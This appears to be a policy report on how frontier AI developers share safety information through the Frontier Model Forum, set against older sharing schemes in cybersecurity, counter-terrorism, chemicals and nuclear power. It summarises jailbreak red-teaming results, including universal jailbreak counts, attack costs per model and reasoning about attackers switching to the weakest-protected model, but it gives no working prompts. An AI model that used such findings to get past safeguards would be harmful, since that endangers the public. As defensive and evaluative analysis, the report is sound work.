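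Sharing reports of suspicious accounts would help much less if the distiller never opened an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that buying conversations from third parties remains hard to stop. The original customers may have looked normal to the developer, so it would have no suspicious account to report to the others.

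The companies also have a strong commercial interest in stopping distillation. The Hindustan Times reports, citing a person familiar with US officials' estimates, that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, which are cheaper to use than the American companies' paid services. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly distilling its models, but by April none of the three American companies had shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation.

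Stopping distillation can protect the public as well as the developer's income, for example when a distilled model can help plan a cyberattack and has no working safeguards. But the agreement permits members to use shared information only for safety and security, and here that purpose is hard to separate from protecting their market. The case for sharing is strongest when members have evidence that a copied model has dangerous capabilities, and weaker when the copy is just a cheaper way to write advertisements.

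The companies share less about distillation than they might, partly because of competition law. People who spoke about the programme said the companies are unsure what the law allows them to exchange and would like the government to clarify it.

### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

As members share more information, they have a greater need for a way to sort it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A company that received all of them with the same urgent label would struggle to decide what to fix first. In May, the FMF warned about such "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context or a clear priority.

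The temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 showed why outsiders also need a common measure of jailbreak severity. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that Amazon had supposedly found a jailbreak in the model, but that it was still unknown whether the flaw was severe or even a jailbreak. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the FMF, but it is unclear whether Amazon shared the finding through the forum's channel. Anthropic and the White House had reportedly begun to develop common benchmarks based on how far an attack bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities it exposed and its practical consequences.

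When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, it published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale. It had worked on the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps trusted security specialists use AI to find and fix software flaws.

The FMF proposed a shared rating system for jailbreaks in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The FMF's system rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak that works on every subject but yields only what a search engine would find could therefore be less urgent than a narrow one that produces working attacks on a power grid.

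A common scale would help members set deadlines, such as one day to warn the others about the most serious flaws. Two companies could still rate the same jailbreak differently, particularly when one of them sells the affected model and would prefer a low score.

### Other developers and governments

The FMF has had a mandate since its founding to build ways of sharing information among companies, governments and other interested groups, but its private channel still connects only companies. In February 2026 it announced plans for a pilot with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring what it might share with governments. As of September, its publications page did not list a new member or the start of a pilot. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google,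 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Governments mostly receive information from companies individually. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels with CAISI. An agency that hears from several companies could notice that they all face the same attacker, but the companies would learn this only if the agency told them, and it may have reasons to keep it secret. Companies are also wary of sharing information because they don't always know whether the public could later obtain it. Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules about this.

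President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a different arrangement, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Many industries already have such centres, through which companies warn each other about cyberattacks. Meserole argues for strengthening existing channels first, because people share sensitive information with those they already trust and a new institution would need time to earn that trust. He presents the FMF's channel as a complement to the centres that serve other industries.

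That division of work could leave gaps. FMF members can fix their own models, but a hospital or water company may need to know about a new AI-assisted attack before the fix is ready. Smaller AI developers may need the same warning but are not part of either system. Unless the FMF opens its channel to them or someone passes the warnings on, they will have to rely on what FMF members choose to publish.

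## Does sharing safeguards among developers lower the risk?

A determined attacker will use the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack. Sharing safeguards therefore lowers the risk mainly by improving protection on the least protected models, and in July 2026 outside testers found that some leading models had very weak safeguards. But sharing can't protect an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and these models trail the frontier by only a few months, so sharing may delay attackers more than it stops them. There is little public evidence on whether the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has achieved even this delay.

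### Why the weakest model matters most

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker tries a dangerous request once on each. One company's safeguards block 95% of such attempts, and the other four each block 50%. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five models block the request is 0.95 × 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the attacker has a 94% chance of getting an answer from at least one. If the best company shares its safeguards and all five models reach 95%, the attacker's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

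The best-protected company can barely lower the overall risk by improving only its own model. If it blocked 99% of attempts instead of 95%, the attacker's overall chance of success would still be about 94%. Raising one of the weak models to 95% would reduce that chance to 89%, and raising a second and a third would reduce it to 79% and then 59%. Raising the last weak model would reduce it to 23%, which is the largest single gain, and an arrangement that reaches every developer but one would miss it.

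A sixth model with equal capability and no safeguards would raise the attacker's chance to 100%, however well the other five were protected. Some attackers don't try every model, so the table compares one who does with one who picks a single model at random.

| Models available | Chance of success if he tries each once | Chance if he picks one at random |
|---|---|---|
| One blocks 95%, four block 50% | 94% | 41% |
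| Four block 95%, one blocks 50% | 59% | 14% |
| All five block 95% | 23% | 5% |
| All five block 95%, plus one with no safeguards | 100% | 21% |

Someone acting on impulse may use the chatbot already on their phone. Sharing safeguards considerably lowers the risk from such people even when an unprotected model exists, particularly if that model is obscure or hard to run.

A persistent attacker who makes ten independent attempts on each of five models would have a 92% chance of at least one success, even if each model blocks 95% of attempts. Better filters are of limited use against such an attacker unless companies also close the attacker's accounts after the first few flags.

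### When shared safeguards fail together

Real safeguards are unlikely to fail fully independently of one another. Developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods, so a disguised request that gets past one model is more likely to get past another. Sharing safeguards would make the models even more alike.

If all five companies used identical safeguards that blocked 95% of attempts, a request that failed on one model would fail on all of them. An attacker who tried one request on all five models would have a 5% chance of success, compared with 23% if the safeguards failed independently. But if he kept disguising the request in new ways, he would find a disguise that worked after about 20 attempts on average, and it would then work on all five models.

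The damage would depend on how quickly the companies warned one another. Suppose each of the five companies needs ten days to notice the disguise and fix the fault, and the attacker moves to the next company whenever one shuts him out. Without warnings, the disguise works for 50 days. If the first company alerts the others and they fix the fault within two days, it works for at most 12. Developers who share a safeguard therefore also need a fast way to warn one another about faults they later find in it.

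Developers could also reduce the danger by sharing the materials used to build a safeguard instead of the finished safeguard. Two companies that received the same list of warning signs could train separate classifiers on different examples, and each might catch some disguised requests that the other missed. Both would probably still miss whatever the list left out. A list about nuclear weapons development, for example, might leave out plans to steal nuclear material.

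Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing by companies reveals weaknesses particular to one developer, and that sharing methods and incidents spares developers from duplicating work or repeating mistakes. He thinks companies can exchange technical expertise in more depth by working together directly than through an intermediary such as the FMF. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, though it concerned the models' own behavior more than misuse.

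### How uneven are the safeguards?

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI compared the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. They assembled 1,500 jailbreaks by combining mostly public techniques. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

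| Model | Developer | FMF member? | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-designed combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | No | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Yes | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Finding a universal jailbreak by random search with the researchers' tools cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. An attacker without those tools would probably pay more, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

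Claude and GPT may still be vulnerable despite the zeros. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and UK AISI had already announced an automated technique that defeats the best-defended systems. They also didn't check whether the answers they obtained were accurate enough to help someone cause harm. But in a sample that people had also labelled, their scoring software missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted only 2% of the failures as successes, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini may be higher.

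These results resemble the first row of the five-model example, where an attacker stopped by the best safeguards can switch to another model. They also show that FMF membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, since Google helped found the FMF and its members had signed their information-sharing agreement about 16 months earlier.

Timm and colleagues say that developers could prevent the failures with publicly described methods that other companies already use, so a lack of secret information was probably not the main reason for Gemini's weakness. If they are right, the weaker companies needed time, money or willingness more than a confidential warning. But the researchers also note that the strongest safeguards appear to have come from more than a year of repeated improvement. Sharing test cases and training examples might help another company reach that level sooner.

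Developers outside the FMF can also improve their safeguards. The expert-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. The number in the other four fields stayed about the same or grew. The researchers did not establish what xAI had changed.

Weak safeguards at one company can also give another a reason to relax its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. It found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic said in its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without similar protection, because its own model would then add little risk. Google DeepMind added a comparable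 provision when it revised its policy.

Anthropic has since replaced the version that the researchers examined. But the reasoning behind such clauses follows from the example, since a safeguard that is 95% effective adds little once an equally capable model is available without safeguards. The same reasoning strengthens the case for sharing, because when the developer with the weakest safeguards improves them, the others lose an argument for doing less.

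### Reaching developers outside the Forum

Developers that sell access to their models can use nearly everything FMF members share, whether or not they belong to the forum. xAI could test Grok against a repository of jailbreaks, or add a classifier, just as Google could. Some Chinese companies also keep models on their own computers. Alibaba, for example, has offered some Qwen models only through its service and others as downloads.

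Outside researchers can sometimes warn these companies when competitors can't or won't. Before publishing their results, Timm and colleagues sent frontier companies an unredacted report so the companies could correct errors and improve their security. They also offer it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. Sharing this way doesn't require anyone to join an industry body, but it covers only what outsiders can find by attacking a finished product. Outsiders can't warn a competitor about an unreleased model or report what a company has learned from its own users.

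A government-run centre could reach more developers than the FMF, depending on its design. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that the information centre proposed in President Trump's AI Action Plan would serve only critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, and leave out the companies that develop frontier models. It recommends a centre that connects frontier developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. Developers outside the FMF could then learn about attacks on their competitors, but they would also have to trust a government with information about their own weaknesses. Chinese developers would probably not join a centre that included American security agencies.

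### Open-weight models and the value of a few months

For open-weight models, the important question is how soon they gain the dangerous capabilities of closed models, which run on their developers' computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests, the average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

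Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimates six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in its October comparison. The two organisations tested different models in different ways, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

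Neither organisation measured the lag for biological weapons. It could be longer than four months if developers of open-weight models filter dangerous material from their training data, or shorter if the relevant knowledge is easy to find and the models only need to explain it.

With a four-month lag, a dangerous capability that first appeared in a closed model in January would reach an open-weight model around May, and with a seven-month lag, around August. Strong safeguards on closed models could keep most people from using the capability until then. That delay is valuable, but delays for different capabilities don't accumulate. When each one ends, anyone with the necessary equipment can use that capability without a company watching.

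The world gets the whole delay only if every closed model with the capability has strong safeguards. On Epoch AI's index in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, close to GPT-5.5 at 158.2. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but the estimates suggest that an attacker looking for a capable, weakly protected model would have done better with Gemini than with Kimi. Better safeguards on Gemini would have pushed the attacker towards the less capable model. Sharing safeguards can achieve this kind of gain even though open-weight models exist.

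FMF members also release open-weight models. Google has published Gemma 4, and OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Epoch AI's index placed gpt-oss-120b about nine points below GPT-5, which came out the same month. A company that keeps its most capable models closed can therefore still add to the supply of models without lasting safeguards, though Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b were well behind the frontier.

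### What can people do with the extra time?

In cybersecurity, defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. A trusted security team with early access to a closed model could search widely used programs for flaws, and the programs' makers could fix them. When an open-weight model caught up four months later, attackers would have fewer flaws left to find.

But publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw, leaving users exposed until the update reaches them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click.

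Software makers could respond by keeping fixes private until the updates are ready, or by delivering updates faster. A few months may be enough for a browser's makers to change how they release fixes, but it is much less likely to be enough for a water company or hospital that runs old equipment and can't easily shut it down for repairs. These organisations would benefit from a delay only if somebody told them early what to prepare for.

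The UK institute draws a similar conclusion from its own measurements. It warns that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, The Decoder reports. The open models it tested were also much cheaper to run than the closed ones, so attackers could afford more attempts.

Biological defences usually take longer to build. Governments can improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop better ways to detect an outbreak, but they can't do much of this from scratch in four months, so a delay is most useful when the work is already under way. A delay could also give researchers time to learn whether a new model helps beginners in the laboratory, although a trial like the one in 2025 would take much of the four months.

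Developers of open-weight models can also use the time. If a closed developer shared its tests for a dangerous capability, open-weight developers could check their next model before publishing the weights and filter the training data if necessary. The classifier that flags dangerous conversations might also help select the documents to remove. Open-weight developers would need the tests well before release, because filtering has to happen before training.

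Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows how short the final stage before a model's weights are published can be. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot first released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. The Decoder reports that in the agencies' tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing software attacks or helping with offensive operations. Eleven days is enough time to discover such a problem, but probably not enough to retrain the model and test the result.

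### Has another developer adopted the nuclear classifier?

The nuclear classifier would be a good test of whether developers can reuse each other's safeguards, because another company would find it hard to get the knowledge behind it without the NNSA. Neither Anthropic's offer to share its approach nor the FMF's published accounts show whether another developer has adopted it.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says its members have shared "enhanced safety protocols," which may or may not include the method behind a nuclear classifier. The FMF describes only broad types of information, so if its accounts don't mention a particular safeguard, that is weak evidence that members didn't share it.

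Another company's system card, the document that many developers publish about a new model's abilities and safeguards, could provide better evidence. In it, the company could say that it had used the NNSA's warning signs and report how often its classifier missed harmful conversations or flagged innocent ones. A company that had adopted the classifier might still leave out these details for security reasons.

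GPT-5.6 Sol's result in the FAR.AI tests is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that sharing safeguards helps. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for the model in any of the five fields they tested, one of which was radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI evidently had strong protection against the attacks they tried, but it may have learned something from Anthropic and the NNSA or reached the same result by itself.

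A company that wanted to use the classifier would have to connect it to its own review process and check it against its own model's answers. It couldn't rely on Anthropic's published error rates, because its customers might ask different nuclear questions, which could change the number of false alarms. It might also need the NNSA's permission to use the list of warning signs, and the agency's help labeling difficult examples. Sharing would save the company much of the original work, but the company would still need engineers, reviewers and probably a relationship with the government.

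Other company policies suggest that developers share safeguards in some form, as well as warnings. According to Stelling and colleagues, Amazon's policy describes using the FMF to exchange both signs of threats and "responses and mitigation", and Microsoft appears to give the FMF substantial detail about its mitigations. But these policies describe what a company intends to do, so they don't show what other companies did with the help.

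### What companies promise and disclose

Two outside studies looked at information sharing more systematically. In one, Wang and colleagues examined whether the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

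Four of the questions were about sharing information. All 16 companies had joined a forum or mechanism for it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got credit for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks, which in most cases was the FMF. Nine got credit for sharing information with other companies. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

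Across all 30 questions, the six FMF members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership may have helped, since the FMF publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But the members might have scored well without it, because the FMF selects companies that already publish safety policies, and some of its members are among the richest companies in the world. Credit for belonging to the FMF can't directly explain much of the difference, because each question was worth only 3.3 percentage points.

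The researchers gave no credit for anything a company did privately, so the scores may understate how much information companies shared. The study's evidence also ended three months before the FMF's members signed their agreement. The study therefore shows how little sharing companies had documented before the agreement, but not whether the agreement increased sharing.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 safety policies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure what companies promised rather than what they did. A company received 0% on a criterion if its policy didn't mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%.

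Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90% on sharing information with other companies and governments, while Amazon scored 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. The high scores went to policies that firmly promised to share specified information with named recipients. Anthropic, for instance, promised to tell bodies such as the FMF about potentially dangerous CBRN capabilities. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's policy, so G42's score warrants some caution.

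OpenAI has shared more than its written policy commits it to share. It met all four information-sharing criteria in the White House study, and it later gave UK AISI extensive access to its safeguards. But its policy did not specify what information it would share, so it scored only 10% in the study of policies. Outsiders therefore can't use the policy to predict what OpenAI will share next time, or to complain if it shares less, though the low score doesn't show that OpenAI shares little.

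Developers can also weaken their promises. xAI's February 2025 policy said the company would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version said only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found that six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, had not published the policies they promised in 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made that promise nor published a policy. Several of these companies release capable open-weight models, so some of the developers whose future decisions matter most to a misuser are among those that have disclosed the least.

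### Leaks, free-riders and unverified success

Every new recipient of sensitive information could leak it. If five companies each have a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 5%. A stolen classifier would be especially useful to an attacker, who could test disguised requests against it thousands of times on his own computer without being flagged or losing an account. If several companies used that classifier, the requests that got past it could work against all of them.

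Companies can limit this danger by sharing less than the complete safeguard. One company could test another's model and report the results without handing over its test questions. It could also share warning signs that an agency had already judged safe to release, such as those the NNSA shared with Anthropic. The care needed depends on the material. Many jailbreaks are already public, so leaking another may do limited harm once developers have fixed the flaw. A detailed set of questions and answers about making a pathogen could remain dangerous for years.

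Free-riding is harder to prevent. A company might accept other developers' warnings while spending little on its own testing, and if enough companies did so, there would be fewer warnings to share. But sharing warnings with a free-rider still makes people safer in the short term. A warning isn't used up when another company reads it, and a company that spends little on testing is likely to have the model that most needs fixing.

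Cutting off a company from shared safeguards because it contributes nothing would be a poor punishment, since it would leave the weakest model weaker. Charging the company more, or publishing how much each member contributes, would put pressure on it without withholding a fix from its users. A safety body could still exclude a company that leaked shared information or used it for commercial advantage, because sharing with that company would cause harm.

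A large volume of warnings can also waste a security team's time. The FAR.AI researchers found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with their expert-designed combinations, but many reused a small set of effective techniques, so handling them as 385 separate faults would create a lot of unnecessary work. Grouping them by underlying weakness would shorten the list, and a severity scale such as the one the FMF has proposed would help the team decide where to start. Blocking the exact wording of each jailbreak would achieve little, since an attacker could easily rephrase it.

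The FMF has published no figures to support its claims of success. Repeated outside tests of companies' safeguards could provide some of the missing evidence without exposing the shared material. If sharing works, weaker FMF members should catch up with stronger ones and improve faster than similar companies that don't receive the warnings.

The July 2026 tests are too limited to show whether sharing safeguards lowers the risk. They included three FMF members and only one non-member, and did not cover the flagship models of Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. FAR.AI plans to update its results as companies release new models. Even a clear improvement among members could have other causes, such as new laws or higher spending. The evidence that sharing helped would be stronger if members got better at resisting a particular kind of attack soon after receiving a shared warning about it. To make that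 comparison possible, the FMF could record when it distributes each warning and let an independent researcher check the dates in confidence.

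## What happened when other industries shared safety information?

Several older programmes for sharing safety information have run long enough for outsiders to examine their results. In the chemical industry, companies in a voluntary safety programme cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. A nuclear industry body that assesses power plants has the best reputation, but it could turn to a regulator with the power to shut a plant down. A US government service for cyberattack warnings lost about two-thirds of its participants in four years, and an industry database of terrorist content has grown but remains closed to outside checks. Compared with these programmes, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) shares some very usable information, but no outside body backs it with sanctions and nobody independent measures its results.

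### Cyberattack warnings

A 2015 US law set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to exchange information about cyber threats. The following year the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes on technical signs of an attack, called indicators, in a form software can read. An indicator might be the network address an attacker connects from. A hospital's security software could then block that address without anyone reading a report.

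All participants can see the service's public collection. Two further collections, one for federal agencies and one for outside organisations, each require a separate agreement. Industry information-sharing centres can also take part, so a single participant may represent many organisations.

CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviews the service every two years. The figures below, for selected years, are from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

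| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of the swings in volume. In 2022 a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined, and it supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without its more than 8 million items, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. The service could easily shrink again if this company left.

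The volume of warnings is also a poor measure of how useful they were. DHS OIG (2022) reviewed 2019 and 2020, when sharing was rising quickly, and found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. A likely reason, described by Security Magazine, is that the automated system had fixed data fields and favoured volume and speed over context. A hospital can't tell from a network address alone who is using it or what the attacker is likely to do next.

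The service still filled a gap, because organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share such information before the law, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* says that inspectors general from several departments jointly judged the sharing under the law adequate, though barriers remained. The companies that DHS OIG interviewed for its 2025 report also found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants it approached gave any feedback, and none was a federal agency.

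The inspector general's report mentions no penalty for a participant that takes warnings and contributes none. It mainly found that CISA had no final plan for the service beyond 30 September 2025, when the 2015 law was due to expire. Its only recommendation was that CISA weigh the service's costs and benefits and decide whether to keep it. The report also criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit participants after their number fell. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* quotes the previous report, which partly blamed the decline on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. CISA began work on a strategy in September 2024 and had not finished it a year later.

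The FMF could depend just as heavily on one contributor, but it has only six members, so its staff can ask any member that stops sharing why it stopped. That is harder in an automated service with hundreds of participants.

### A shared database of terrorist content

In 2017 four technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), mainly because ISIS was exploiting social media. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can compute a hash, a string of numbers that serves as the file's fingerprint, and add it to a shared database. Other members compare the hash with the files on their own services to find copies. Reconstructing the video from its hash is extremely difficult, so members can warn one another without spreading the material.

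According to GIFCT's annual report (2025), the database held about 2.3 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024. Nearly all of the items were images (330,000) or videos (78,000). GIFCT had 33 members by then and gained a record seven in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). Google, Meta and Microsoft also use the database or are connecting to it, so at least four of the FMF's six members already belong to a second sharing body.

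To join, a company must publicly prohibit terrorist activity on its service, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. These conditions seem to have had some effect. During 2024, four platforms working towards membership published their first transparency report, and two improved their policies on terrorism. Once a company has joined and signed the sharing agreement, it decides for itself whether to remove a matching video, restrict it or leave it up.

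Only members can see the database, and this has drawn most of the criticism. In a July 2020 letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2020), a group of civil society organisations complained of a "persistent lack of transparency". They also feared that governments with seats on GIFCT's advisory committee would use it to censor material without going through legal channels. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, had already called for more accountability when companies decide jointly what to remove. In later slides for the US National Academies, Douek added that there was no procedure for correcting mistakes.

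Mistakes are likely because classifying much of the material requires judgement. Just Security's *GIFCT possibly the most important acronym you've never heard of* reported that 72% of the hashes were labelled "glorification of terrorist acts", one of the most ambiguous categories, and that neither regulators nor researchers could review the content. A news programme and a propaganda channel might use the same footage, and a hash doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

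Members can rate one another's entries, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback. Most of that feedback agreed with the label, but this is only weak evidence that the other 98% are labeled correctly. Old entries are also hard to check because privacy laws require members to delete the original files after a while.

GIFCT has responded to some of the criticism. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT and a similar body with human rights reviews, advisory groups and regular reporting. Researchers from START, an American terrorism research centre, reviewed the database in 2024 and recommended ways to make it more transparent and accurate. GIFCT planned to carry out the recommendations during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

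The published figures give the size of the database and how often GIFCT activated its emergency procedure for attacks with an online element (14 times in 2025, up from seven). They don't show how many copies members removed, or how many they removed wrongly. The FMF's accounts of its own programme have the same weakness.

AI developers could also repeat each other's mistakes. A vaccine researcher can now try another chatbot if one wrongly blocks her question. If every developer trained its classifier on the same flawed list of warning signs, all the chatbots might block the question, and she would have no way to learn why.

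### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Hashes and indicators help companies recognise outsiders who mean harm. In the American chemical industry, the problem was that the public feared the companies themselves. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company could damage the reputation of a careful one.

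In October 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, and members met at workshops to exchange methods that worked. The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply with a trivial reduction, such as using less office paper.

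Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that it had never done so. Instead, it offered help to companies that were slow to make progress, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

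King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the reports of toxic releases that US law requires plants to submit to a public register. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each type of plant and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit and calculated

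relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

A plant with a positive result was dirtier than its peers, and if the result fell from one year to the next, the plant had improved relative to them. Suppose a plant emits 120 units when the prediction is 100, so its result is 20. The next year it emits 105, but the prediction has fallen to 90 because similar plants have also become cleaner. The plant has cut its emissions by 15 units, but its result has fallen by only five.

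Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The slower improvement is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme had made its members worse, but were more confident that it had not helped them improve faster than non-members. Members might also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately.

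Over the same years, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Only the comparison with non-members showed that members' emissions had not fallen faster. Without it, the trade association could have cited the industry-wide fall as proof that the programme worked. The FMF's claims of improvement need a similar comparison.

Even comparing members with non-members can mislead. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led companies outside the programme to clean up faster by drawing public attention to them. If so, the comparison would count that benefit against the programme.

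Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later examined 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. If companies that struggle to reduce pollution are the most likely to join, an effective programme can appear not to work. They therefore used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but it shouldn't directly change the pollution from a Dow plant in Louisiana. This approach assumes that Dow doesn't transfer cleaner methods from one plant to the other, and they ran statistical checks on that assumption.

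They too found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee any more than comparable plants did. In several versions of the analysis, the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%. The average plant's figure was falling by about 6% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly a year of progress.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's work. The representative pointed out that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. Both studies end before these changes, so they don't show whether outside verification made the programme work better.

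### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in 1979 gave nuclear operators a similar reason to worry about their competitors' mistakes, because another accident anywhere could threaten all of them. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which assesses its members' plants and helps them learn from one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), based on well over 100 interviews, describes a transformation in the safety of American plants and presents INPO as a powerful force behind it.

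Unlike Responsible Care, INPO could sanction members by showing its assessments to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. INPO had done this twice by the time King and Lenox wrote, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet" because operators knew it was there even when INPO didn't call on it.

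The FMF worries that companies will stop sharing information if doing so could prompt a regulator to investigate. INPO's record suggests that confidential assessment can keep working despite an occasional disclosure, as long as members expect disclosure only in serious cases. But INPO inspectors can see for themselves that a plant is badly run, whereas the FMF depends on companies to volunteer what they know.

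INPO had other advantages. King and Lenox point out, drawing on Rees, that it dealt with few companies and that government regulation reduced competition among them. An operator that helped another plant run safely was therefore less likely to lose customers to it. FMF members compete fiercely, and a company that spends a month fixing a flaw may see a rival release its model first.

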